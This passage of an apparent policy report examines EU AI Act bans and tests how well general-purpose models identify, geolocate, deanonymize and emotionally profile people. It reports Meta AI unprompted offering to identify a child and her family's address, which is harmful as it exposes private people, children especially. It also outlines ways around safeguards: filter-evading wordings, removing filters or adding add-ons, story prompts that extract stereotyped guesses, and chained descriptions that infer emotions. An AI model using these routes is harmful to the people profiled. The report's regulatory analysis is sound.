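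A laboratory that runs a general assistant with an image editor doesn't advertise nudity, but after Grok it could hardly claim that requests for it were unforeseeable, and users can make them without modifying the system. Whether the assistant is lawful therefore depends on its safeguards. Suppose the laboratory has trained the model to refuse, checks each finished picture for nudity, suspends accounts that keep trying, and answers complaints within a day. If a user then finds a wording that gets through once, the laboratory probably isn't in breach. But if it receives a report of that wording and leaves it working for months, it probably is in breach, because it could easily have fixed the problem.

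A photo doesn't show whether the person in it has consented to the edit, and it isn't always clear whether the person is real. The laboratory's easiest solution is to have the assistant refuse to add nudity to any realistic picture of a person. This goes further than the law requires and inconveniences some artists and consenting adults, but it removes most of the guesswork about consent and whether the person exists.

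The assessment is harder for a widely used assistant. If users make a million forbidden requests a month and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them, the assistant still produces a thousand deepfakes. The Regulation sets no acceptable rate, so one authority might decide that the laboratory has sufficiently reduced the likelihood of deepfakes, while another might decide that a thousand a month is not reliable prevention.

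The third provider publishes an image model for anyone to download. If it publishes only weights, Article 5 doesn't apply to it directly. If it adds an interface, so that people can install the package and start making pictures, it has probably supplied a system and must pass the same test as the laboratory. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse and include a nudity filter in the package, but it has no way to see what people make or suspend their accounts.

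Much then depends on what "significant technical modification" means. Deleting one line of code to switch off a filter doesn't look significant, and the provider should have foreseen it. Retraining the model on a collection of nudes looks more significant. Downloading a small add-on that somebody else has trained falls between the two, because it may change the model a lot but takes the user only a few clicks. If authorities judge a modification by the user's effort, open releases will need safeguards inside the model. If they judge it by how much the model changes, a provider could often leave the problem to whoever made the add-on.

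Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that people who remove a model's protections and misuse it should be liable, and that Article 5 should then apply to the system they create. This is fair to a developer that took reasonable care, and it protects open-source work from a duty nobody could fulfil. It helps victims less if the person who removed the protections is anonymous. Correction is also less effective after an open release, because the provider can publish a safer version but can't recall copies people already have. The legislators accepted this limit when they made the duty to correct depend on how the provider released the system.

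### Who decides what is adequate?

Providers have an obvious reason to complain about this test, because the Regulation imposes very large fines for lacking "reasonable and adequate" safeguards without describing them in enough detail for anyone to be sure of having them. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann asked for a law that clearly defined when image, video and audio systems would fall under the ban, but the final text still leaves much of that to judgement. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000, which is still a lot of money for misjudging whether its safeguards are adequate.

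One argument for the flexible wording is that the details have to come from the state of the art. A law that named particular filters in July 2026 would soon be out of date, and a provider could install all of them and still ignore a new way around them. The wording also protects providers whose systems have another purpose, because they only have to take reasonable and adequate measures. The European Parliament and Council cite this limit in the preamble to argue that the ban is proportionate.

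This reply is a convincing argument against a fixed list, but it doesn't settle the standard. "State of the art" could mean the best protection that any laboratory has achieved or the best that a small company can buy. If most of the industry used weak filters, matching them shouldn't be enough to comply, and the requirement that measures demonstrably work guards against providers doing only that. But somebody then has to specify which attacks to test, how many times to try them, and how many successes are too many. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have had to comply before the official explanation is final.

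Testing is also difficult because a realistic test could itself create a deepfake of a real person. The preamble explicitly mentions testing in connection with child sexual abuse material. For adults, testers can use photos of people who have consented. Invented faces are a poor substitute, since a site could truthfully say that it had not undressed a real person. Mantzarlis suggests either giving regulators full insight into how these sites process photos or creating a legal safe harbour for tests that use real photos donated for the purpose.

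### Would the same test work for emotion recognition?

Article 5(1a) applies only to the two new points, so for the older bans providers have only the milder advice in the 2025 guidelines.

If legislators copied the new test into the ban on reading emotions at work and in education, a general assistant that handles images or sound would meet the first three conditions. It is foreseeable that a recruiter will ask how a candidate felt, the assistant can answer repeatedly, and nobody has to modify it. Whether the ban applied would then depend on whether the provider had safeguards that reliably prevented this use. A filter can detect a sentence about somebody's mood, but not whether a friend or a recruiter asked for it.

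A filter can't see consent in a picture, because a nude of a consenting adult can look exactly like a nude of someone who never agreed. The deepfake test still works because a general assistant loses little by refusing to undress anyone, and people with a lawful reason can go to a specialised service that collects proof of consent. An assistant that never mentioned feelings would be much less useful, including to the blind people who rely on it. And while the person in a picture can confirm that they agreed to it, a user can't easily prove that a video didn't come from a job interview.

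Parts of the test would still transfer. The duty to correct observed or reported misuse doesn't require the provider to guess anyone's purpose in advance. Legislators could also limit the duty to prevent misuse to cases where the provider knows the setting, such as when it supplies a version of its assistant for recruitment software. Blocking that version from judging candidates' moods from their faces and voices would refuse far fewer lawful requests than the same block on a general-purpose assistant.

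The whole test would fit the ban on biometric categorisation better. That ban applies in every setting, so the provider doesn't need to know where a photo was taken. There are also few lawful reasons to ask an assistant to infer a stranger's sexual orientation or religion from their face, so a provider could refuse nearly all such requests with little effect on other users. Race is harder, because researchers and blind users can have good reasons to ask about it. At present, a general assistant that infers such traits for anyone who asks might fall outside the ban, because inferring them isn't its objective. Under a test like the new one, its provider would have to show that it had taken adequate measures to prevent such inferences.

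## How well can general-purpose models identify people?

A general-purpose model can identify someone in a picture in four ways. It may recognise a famous face from its training, or compare the face with a picture of someone whose name the user already knows. It may read clues in the picture, such as a badge, a caption or a recognisable street. Or it may act as an agent, searching the web and following up what it finds.

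The EU's ban on live remote biometric identification covers only searches that use biometric data, so it doesn't apply when a police officer has a model read a name badge. In published tests, general-purpose models do poorly at comparing strangers' faces, which is the kind of search the legislators had in mind. They do much better at reading clues and searching the web, which the ban doesn't cover.

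### Famous faces

*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) tested how well CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image model, could recall celebrities' names from their photos. Each photo of 500 celebrities was matched against a list of all 500 names, and CLIP's best match was correct up to 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. CLIP needed only the list of names, whereas conventional face recognition needs a gallery, a stored set of faces with names attached.

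An assistant asked who is in a photo has to produce the name without a list to choose from, and results vary. In *Mandela-Bench* (2026), a test built around well-known images, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 391 of 594 images of people (66%) and Kimi K3, an open-weights model, recognised 414 (70%). GPT-5.6 recognised 116 of 185 (63%). The models may sometimes have remembered the famous picture rather than the face. Other recent models do much worse. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the open model InternVL3.5-14B named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly in all four photos of each, but never recognised Lionel Messi and twice took him for Cristiano Ronaldo.

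How well a model recalls someone depends partly on their fame. *NAMESAKES* (2026) tested image generators on 1,269 names from Wikipedia and found that they drew people more accurately when those people's pages had more views. The correlation was only moderate (0.36 to 0.53, where 1 would be perfect), so the models have also memorized some fairly obscure people. Recall also makes public figures easier to track. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026) searched Instagram pictures for election front-runners. The conventional method needed a database with about 15 images of each candidate, whereas GPT-4o needed only a written request.

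### Comparing two faces

Models can't recognize most people from memory, so the user has to supply a reference picture. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave 27 open models pairs of photos and asked whether both showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Nine of the models averaged within half a percentage point of that.

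The best general-purpose model, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1% on the six main tests, while a specialised face recognition model averaged 97.3%. The gap was small for easy pairs and very large for hard ones:

| Pairs of photos | Qwen2-VL-7B | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photos (LFW) | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| One frontal view, one profile (CFP-FP) | 86.9% | 98.3% |
| Different poses (CPLFW) | 75.3% | 92.1% |
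| Different ages (CALFW) | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| Four ethnic groups (RFW) | 67.8% | 98.4% |
| About 30 years apart (AgeDB-30) | 66.0% | 98.3% |

None of the eight models that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested on RFW reached 70%. Larger models weren't reliably better either, since the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version.

Accuracy figures like these don't show which kind of mistake a model makes. A face recognition system usually gives each pair of images a similarity score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. The equal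 error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. Lower is better, and 50% is no better than guessing.

Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, measured these rates by asking nine open models to score, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that two images showed the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two different scores. On IJB-C, a collection of photos and video frames, Qwen2-VL-7B had the lowest equal error rate of the general-purpose models, at 8.5%. FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned for faces, reached 5.1%. On RFW, those rates rose to 34.4% and 29.5%.

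Öztürk and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of pictures. IJB-C supplied about 20 images on average for each side of a comparison, and the researchers averaged the scores of all pairs, which cancelled out many mistakes. RFW supplied fewer than four. Results from a single snapshot of a stranger should therefore be closer to those on RFW. All eight models did worst on African faces in that test. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, had an equal error rate of 39.6% on African faces and 24.4% on Asian faces. On IJB-C, however, five of the eight did worst on white faces.

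Both tests cover only open models, and mostly small ones. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel left out commercial models because the licences of the face collections didn't allow their use. The Decoder claimed in a headline that GPT-4 matched facial recognition algorithms, so the largest commercial models may well be better than these results suggest. The two benchmarks can't show how well the frontier models of late 2026 compare strangers' faces.

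### From one pair to a crowd

Suppose the police have a photo of an unknown man and compare it with a gallery of one million faces, using a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%. That sounds strict, because the system correctly rejects 999 out of every 1,000 strangers. But the police are making a million comparisons, so on average they get

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false matches.

At this threshold, the best model that Öztürk and colleagues tested on IJB-C recognised only about 26% of the pairs that showed the same person. The police would have around 1,000 wrong names, and nearly three times out of four they would miss the man himself. To reduce the false matches to one on average, they would need a false match rate of one in a million. Some of the models couldn't reach even 0.1%, because their scores were too coarse.

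If 10,000 people walk past a live camera in a station and the police compare each of them with a watchlist of 100 suspects, that is also a million comparisons and about 1,000 false alarms. The method is also slow. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a powerful chip to test each model on 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, although each comparison could involve many images. So a model that seems good at comparing pairs may still be useless for identifying people in a crowd.

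A general-purpose model could still be useful for identifying someone in a small group. An employer with 50 staff might want to know whether one of them is the woman in a photo of a protest. At a looser false match rate of 1%, 50 comparisons produce half a false match on average, and Qwen2-VL-7B recognised 60% of the true pairs on IJB-C at that threshold. An employer with plenty of pictures of each worker could learn a lot from these comparisons and check the few matches by eye. The ban on live identification wouldn't stop this, though data protection law might.

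### Voices

General-purpose models that handle sound are even worse at telling people apart. *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (2025) asked two open models whether two recordings had the same speaker. Many results were close to 50%, and none reached 75%. *TS-SP* (2026) reported an equal error rate of 32.0% for the best of three open models on a standard set of celebrity voices. Another of the three, Qwen2-Audio, answered "yes" to every pair.

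These models are much better at telling what kind of person is speaking than who it is. *SpeakerCard-1M* (2026) had models choose which of two descriptions fitted a voice. When the descriptions differed in the speaker's gender, the best model was right 97% of the time. For accent, the best result was 82%. When the wrong description closely resembled the right one, every model, including OpenAI's GPT audio mini, scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

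This weakness is a poor safeguard for open-weights models, because retraining can remove much of it. In *TS-SP*, a fairly simple form of retraining reduced the equal error rate from 32.0% to 7.0%. A developer who publishes an audio model that can't recognise voices may therefore be giving others most of what they need to build a voice-recognition model.

### Putting clues together

A photo often contains information about a person besides their face. A parcel on a kitchen table may show a surname, and a second photo of the same kitchen may show a child in a school uniform. Together, the two photos may identify the family even though neither does alone.

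In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models on this kind of linking. They invented 40 people and gave each one ten images and a written description, with faces, names, addresses and travel details spread across them. Some tasks asked whether different images belonged to the same person. Others required several steps, such as going from a face to a place and then to an identity. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 0.87 out of 1 on these tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.83. A version of Qwen3-VL with only 4 billion parameters also scored 0.87, so this ability doesn't require a large model or a company's servers.

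GPT-5 scored only 0.46, but Sun and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and GPT-5 refused 45% of the tasks. It was right 91% of the time when it answered. Excluding refusals similarly raises GPT-4o's score from 0.56 to 0.92. The higher figures may overstate both models' abilities if they refused the harder tasks more often, but the low overall scores are clearly due more to refusals than to a lack of ability.

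MultiPriv shows that many models can connect clues about a person when those clues exist, but it can't show how often real photos reveal people's identities. Sun and colleagues made sure the test contained useful clues, whereas a real person's pictures may be blurred, contradictory or uninformative. They acknowledge this, and also that 40 invented people are a small sample.

### Working out where somebody took a photo

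Location is an especially useful clue, since a photo of someone on their doorstep can lead to an address and then to a name. General-purpose models have been good at working out where photos were taken for some time. In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,816 recent street views and found that GPT-4o named the right country for 98% of them, the right city for 60% and the right ZIP code for 27%. The models they tested rarely refused. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) summarises results for a later model, OpenAI's o3, on the DoxBench photo set. When o3 could search the web and zoom in, its median error on photos of people at private homes was 1.09 km.

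Because street views can contain signs and other giveaways, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world that left out famous landmarks and anything else that directly revealed the place. They had Gemini 3 Flash list the visible clues and then narrow down the location step by step. It came within 1 km for 25.7% of the photos and within 25 km for 58.5%, at about 17 cents per photo.

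Broad features such as climate and vegetation mostly helped the model find the right region, while small local details helped it find the neighbourhood. When Shi and colleagues edited a few of those details to suggest a different place, the share of photos that Gemini located within 1 km fell to 3.8%. Editing photos this way before posting them can therefore make them harder to locate, but few people will do it.

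In *Where or Who?* (November 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had made specialised location tools look better than they were. In most of the standard tests, more than half the photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data the tools learned from or searched, so the tools could often match a photo to its photographer's other pictures without recognising the place. When the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from the search database, the share of Flickr photos that the leading tool placed within 1 km of the correct location fell from 32.7% to 12.1%. The general-purpose models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 24.3% and 17.2% within 1 km, without special training for the task.

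A general-purpose model can beat the specialised tools at identifying places, but not faces. The figures for Gemini and GPT could be too high if their training data included these public Flickr photos, which outsiders can't check. Locating a photo to within 1 km still leaves many possible homes, at least in a city, but a stalker who already knows roughly where somebody lives may need only one more clue to find the address.

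### Searching the web

An agent can search for missing clues. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could identify people from their anonymous writing. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify the user.

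It correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but this might have taken hours for each person. The low price matters more than the success rate, because it means someone could practically try this on everybody in a forum instead of on a few valuable targets.

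People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying very hard to be anonymous, and Lermen and colleagues say these people's profiles, even after editing, are much easier to identify than most real anonymous accounts. In a more realistic second test, the researchers gave the agent 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some of the identifying details. The agent appeared to name nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge this by hand. Nine out of 33 is much less than 67%, but the interviewees had reason to think they were anonymous.

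Search also puts private people in photos at greater risk. A model may not recognise a woman sitting beside a well-known chief executive, but it may recognise him, find his company's website and look for her among the managers. If it picks her out by her job title, it has identified her without comparing any faces. An agent could also upload her picture to a face search engine such as PimEyes, if its provider allows that, and the model's own weakness at comparing faces would then no longer protect her.

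### Identification that nobody asked for

In each of these tests, somebody told the model to identify a person or a place, but in September 2026 Meta's assistant suggested identifying a child without being asked. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her young daughters. The girl's face was visible, but Robins hadn't given her name. Under the video on Facebook, Meta AI displayed a clickable question: "Who's the child passenger?"

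When Robins clicked, the assistant named both of her daughters, including the one who wasn't in the video. It then suggested a question about their ages and answered it using birthday posts and a birth announcement. Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026) adds that another suggested question was "Where does Kalie Robins live?" By her account, the assistant then combined old posts about where she had lived with newer information.

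Nothing in the reports shows that Meta AI used face recognition to match the girl with other pictures. According to Harrison Dupré, the assistant seemingly combined information from Robins's page with years of posts, mostly by relatives such as the children's grandparents. The assistant could probably have guessed the names from the identity of the video's owner, without using the child's image.

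The case also doesn't show that a stranger would have received the same answers. Meta told reporters that the feature uses information the user can already access, and Robins could presumably see her family's posts. The evidence is mainly her own account and screenshots, but Meta didn't deny that the assistant had offered these questions. The company said that Robins should not have received them, that it had "missed the mark" and that it had fixed the problem, as Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026) also reported.

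Meta's own product suggested identifying a child, so Meta could stop such suggestions without knowing any user's purpose or refusing anyone's request.

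## How well can they read emotions, guess sensitive traits and score people?

General-purpose models can produce claims that an employee is resentful, a stranger is gay or a tenant is unreliable. These claims are much harder to check than the name of a person in a photo, which somebody can usually verify. Most tests measure only whether a claim matches what other people would have said, and those people may be wrong.

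### Emotions in faces

In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 general-purpose models on 11,072 photos of faces, asking them to pick an emotion from a short list. Random guessing would have been right about 13% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 61.6%, and InternVL3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, reached 60.6%.

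Accuracy depends heavily on the emotion. Gemini scored 82% on happy faces, 49% on angry ones and 9% on contemptuous ones. An employer looking for discontented staff would presumably care more about anger and contempt, so the overall figure overstates the model's usefulness for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues also retrained an open model with 7 billion parameters on a large collection of labelled faces, and it then beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. As with recognising voices, a weak result for an open-weights model therefore offers little lasting protection, because retraining can improve it.

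OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored only 23%. Zhang and colleagues explain that these models tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry, but that can't be the whole explanation, because other models did far better with the same pictures. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 90% on a well-known psychological test in which people match photos of eyes with words for states of mind, while 17,680 people averaged 71%. On a second version, GPT-4o scored 83% and people averaged 62%. GPT-4o may have come across some of the pictures and answers in training, but these scores make it hard to believe that it can't recognise a smile. Its "neutral" answers could partly reflect a trained reluctance to judge faces, which an accuracy score can't distinguish from inability.

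Even people find moving faces hard to read. For *Chehre* (2026), Azari, Stanley and colleagues asked 203 people to act out 40 emojis on camera and transferred their movements to computer-generated faces. About 30 other people labelled each of the 2,111 videos. Their agreement was only 0.305, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash's first choice matched people's top-rated label in 43.5% of the videos, and GPT-5.6 Terra's did in 42.7%. Both models matched that label in about 60% of the 300 videos that people found clearest and about 30% of the 300 that divided them most. Azari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Terra with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it might do better in normal use.

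### Emotions in voices and words

Models that process sound get much of their information about emotion from the words. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used recordings of actors saying neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotional tones. From the recording alone, none of the five models got more than 35% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, the best result was 22.7%, below the 32.6% that a model would have got by always choosing the most common emotion.

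Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 34% on the neutral sentences, but *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) reports 72% for it on a different set of questions about emotion and manner of speaking. A single benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do with real voicemails.

Several studies suggest that these models read emotion better from words than from tone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tested models on tasks that depended on the speaker's emotion, and even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 55% to 65%. When the researchers wrote the emotion into the transcript, GPT-4o scored between 84% and 93%. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues at Hume AI, a company that develops voice AI, point out in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) that "I'm fine" can express reassurance, irritation or distress, and found that some voice assistants still respond mainly to the transcript.

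The EU's ban on emotion recognition probably doesn't cover text, and an employer who has a voicemail transcribed for that reason may lose very little accuracy. *AHELM* (2025) compared models that process sound directly with simple combinations of a transcription program and GPT-4o. The combinations took second to fourth place at detecting emotions.

Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models*, tested models on 332 short clips from Chinese films, television dramas and interviews. They scored the models out of 100 for naming the right emotions without adding wrong ones. The models scored 55.0 from the subtitles alone, 47.2 from the sound alone, 57.6 from the video alone and only 61.0 from all three combined. Text might be less informative in an office, because employees may avoid putting their feelings into words as scriptwriters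 often do. But if these results are even roughly representative, employers can still learn from text most of what they could have learned from the banned data.

### Do expressions reveal feelings?

The benchmarks treat people's labels for faces and voices as the correct answers. This assumes that people can reliably tell what others feel, and psychologists disagree about whether they can.

According to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, basic emotion theory proposes that a small set of emotions each have a consistent expression that others can read. The theory of constructed emotion proposes that observers make a best guess at the emotion from everything they know, including the situation. On the second view, a frown might mean anger during an argument and concentration during an exam.

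There is strong evidence against a simple link between emotions and facial expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a combined analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation between six emotions and their supposed expressions was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. On average, people experiencing an emotion showed the expected expression only 22% of the time. Some emotions, such as envy, jealousy and regret, may have no distinctive facial expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*.

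Faces can be misleading on video calls, which employers could easily record. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, researchers made speakers feel angry, sad or joyful, and the speakers' own reports confirmed that this had worked. But the speakers' faces showed no significant difference in anger or sadness between the three conditions. Angry speakers also showed about as much joy as joyful ones, perhaps out of politeness. A system that measured smiles in these calls could have reported that the angry speakers were happy.

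The best evidence that expressions do reveal feelings comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked the viewers what they had felt. Averaged across the viewers of each video, expressions predicted reported feelings well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. Participants had also been told to use their faces expressively, while employees in a meeting may try hard not to. Some of the researchers work at Hume AI.

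These findings are easier to reconcile than the theories. Faces carry some information about feelings, and averaging over many people cancels out much of the individual variation. An employer who showed 200 employees a video about a pay freeze might get a fairly good estimate from their faces of how the workforce felt, but would still have poor grounds for deciding that a particular employee was angry.

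### Agreeing with observers and being wrong

A model can agree with observers and still be wrong about the person, because observers often misread a person in the same way. If five people label a concentrating worker as annoyed, "annoyed" becomes the correct answer in the test, and a model gets a point for giving it.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcasts and tested them on 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings. The ratings covered activation (how calm or excited somebody is) and valence (how negative or positive they feel). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model that used the audio recordings scored 0.48 for activation against observers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own, so its predictions revealed almost nothing about how excited the speakers said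 they felt.

Valence, meaning how positive or negative a feeling is, was easier to predict. Given only the transcripts, OpenAI's open general-purpose model gpt-oss-20B scored 0.34 against the speakers' own ratings. It scored about 0.8 on monologues about matters of great importance to the speaker. So an employee who talks about a divorce or a sick child may reveal far more about their feelings than one who discusses a budget.

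People can also misjudge or misreport their own feelings, so a mismatch doesn't prove the observer was wrong. But if an employer claims to know that an employee is unhappy, the employee's own account is surely relevant evidence, and benchmarks based on observers' judgments leave it out. Mismatches occur with text too. In the customer service chats that *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) examined, agreement between participants' own emotion labels and outsiders' labels was only about 0.21.

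General-purpose models have an advantage over older emotion detectors because they can use the situation. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, compared Gemini with an older system on 36 videos of people doing crafts with a robot's help. The older system tended to describe the people more negatively than human observers did, whereas Gemini more often described them as focused or content. Gemini's descriptions were closer to the observers' (0.86 on a similarity scale, compared with 0.77). When each system could use only one emotion word, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Gemini's advantage seems to have come largely from describing the scene, which nobody would want to ban.

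### Real signals and stereotypes

Faces contain real information about some traits. Xu and colleagues gave models 435 selfies and ID photos and found that the models could accurately predict attributes such as age and ethnicity. GPT-4V had the highest success rate, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 refused. Voices also contain such information, but models use it less well. *Beyond the Transcript* reports scores of 48% for Gemma-4 12B and 63% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about speakers' demographics.

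Sexual orientation is different, because a model may have learned only what people expect gay people to look like. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) studied this with 1,002 AI-generated faces and two image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. When asked whether the person in a photo was gay or straight, both models consistently refused, typically answering that appearance can't show this. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90% of the time.

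The same models usually complied when Datta and colleagues asked them to make a person "look gay" or "look straight". Google's model refused at most 0.11% of these requests on any of the three sets of faces, and OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30%. OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then complied with an identical one.

The researchers then trained simple image classifiers to tell the two kinds of edited picture apart. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the models had made only random changes. Hair contributed especially strongly in female-looking faces, which fits an old stereotype about lesbians and short hair. The models also complied with more than 97% of requests to make people look as if they did or didn't have a criminal record, and classifiers could usually tell those pictures apart too.

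The experiment shows that the models have learned stereotypes and can apply them, even though they refuse to state them as guesses. It doesn't show that a model can tell who is gay or has been to prison, because the faces weren't of real people and there were no correct answers.

The stereotypes can also appear in text the models write. Datta and colleagues gave the edited pictures back to the models without revealing how they had changed them, and asked for a short sketch of the person as a character in a novel. Jobs in fashion and theatre came up more often in sketches of the "gay" versions, and sports such as soccer in sketches of the "straight" ones. So a user who can't get a direct answer about somebody's orientation might still get a disguised guess, based on a haircut, by asking for a story.

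Some earlier researchers claimed that software could detect sexual orientation from real photos. Datta and colleagues explain that critics replied that such systems probably pick up how people present themselves, not a biological sign. Hairstyles and clothes can signal orientation if some gay people choose them to be recognised. But this signal is weakest for people who are hiding their orientation, and they may have the most to lose from a guess. Datta and colleagues note that same-sex activity is a crime in 66 countries.

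Other clues can be much more reliable than a face. A photo may show somebody carrying a union banner or praying in a mosque, and a person's old posts may mention a husband or a party meeting. A model can infer sensitive traits from these clues with only ordinary reading and common sense. This method is the most likely to be right, but the EU's ban on biometric categorisation doesn't cover it because the clues don't come from the body or voice. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which are the most likely to rely on stereotypes.

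### Scoring people

A model can produce a social score with the same abilities it uses for ordinary tasks. Suppose a landlord gives an assistant a folder about an applicant and asks for a reliability rating from 1 to 10. The folder contains two late rent payments, a neighbour's complaint about noise and some angry posts about a football club. The assistant reads the documents, picks out the facts that matter, weighs them and writes "4". It does much the same when a lawyer asks for the strongest points in a case file or a teacher asks for a first mark on an essay.

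Researchers already use general-purpose models in this way. El-Tawil and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-20B to score how personally important each monologue was to its speaker, from 1 to 5. They didn't train the model for the task, and they checked a random tenth of the scores by hand for obvious errors. Their purpose was harmless, but a landlord could follow the same procedure with a different prompt.

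It is less clear what such a score measures, because the instructions can affect it. Azari and colleagues had models rate how well various labels fitted a face, from 0 to 3, and changed only the description of the observer the model was told to play. When they told Qwen2.5-Omni to be unfriendly and dominant, it rated one face as more desperate and annoyed. An employer who begins a prompt with "you are a strict assessor" may therefore get worse scores for the same people. The ratings also varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt with some randomness in the model's output, as is normal for chat assistants.

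Irrelevant traits can affect a judgement too. Xu and colleagues tested models for bias with more than 12,000 prompts about images, including some about decisions, and found severe unfairness. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the worst of the models that answer questions about images. In Datta and colleagues' character sketches, changing someone's appearance was enough to change the job a model imagined for them, which suggests how this might happen. If the landlord's folder includes a photo, the applicant's looks might partly determine her score even though the model attributes it entirely to her late payments.

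A score can also look more precise than it is. The model that rated the similarity of faces, for example, gave only two different scores. A landlord who sees only one applicant's "4" can't tell whether the model would give half of all applicants the same score.

### Stored facts and general skills

A model that recognises a politician from memory has stored the link between a face and a name. A provider can test for such links with photos of well-known people. In principle, though not necessarily in practice, it could also remove one without affecting much else, because a model can describe a senator's coat without having stored her name. This applies only to recognition from memory, since identifying a stranger by combining clues also relies on general skills.

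Emotion reading relies on general abilities rather than a list of facts. Han and colleagues had one set of models describe a clip's picture and sound objectively, without looking for emotions, then gave the descriptions and subtitles to a text model. The text model could still infer emotions, though it missed more of them than when the descriptions pointed out emotional clues. The emotions it did name were right about as often. If a provider stopped its image model from naming emotions, a manager could ask it to describe everyone's eyebrows and mouths and have another model interpret the description. To prevent that, the provider would have to stop the first model from describing faces or the second from understanding people, and both abilities have many lawful uses.

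Testing what a model can do is even less useful for scoring, because practically every competent model can score people. Such a test wouldn't help an inspector find a landlord who does so unlawfully. The useful evidence is in the landlord's folder, the prompt and the rejection letter. For emotion reading at work, it is in the recordings an employer uploads and what happens to the employees afterwards.

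### Does inaccuracy weaken the case for a ban?

A ban on emotion recognition may matter even if the technology works poorly, although a wrong guess reveals nothing private. Employers have little reason to pay for a useless emotion detector, but a company that already pays for a general assistant can ask it about an employee's mood at almost no extra cost, so the answer doesn't have to be very good to be tempting. The employer may also never discover that the answers are wrong, because nobody records what employees really felt.

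A system's mistakes can do a lot of harm even if it is right more often than chance. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are deeply unhappy, and a system detects 60% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It flags 30 unhappy employees and 190 others, so about six in seven flags are wrong. The system may also misjudge the same people repeatedly. *From seeing to showing* describes people with Möbius syndrome, who have feelings but can't move their faces to show them, and people with schizophrenia, whose expressions are often flat or don't match their emotions. An employee can't easily disprove a claim about her own feelings, and looking upset about it may make things worse.

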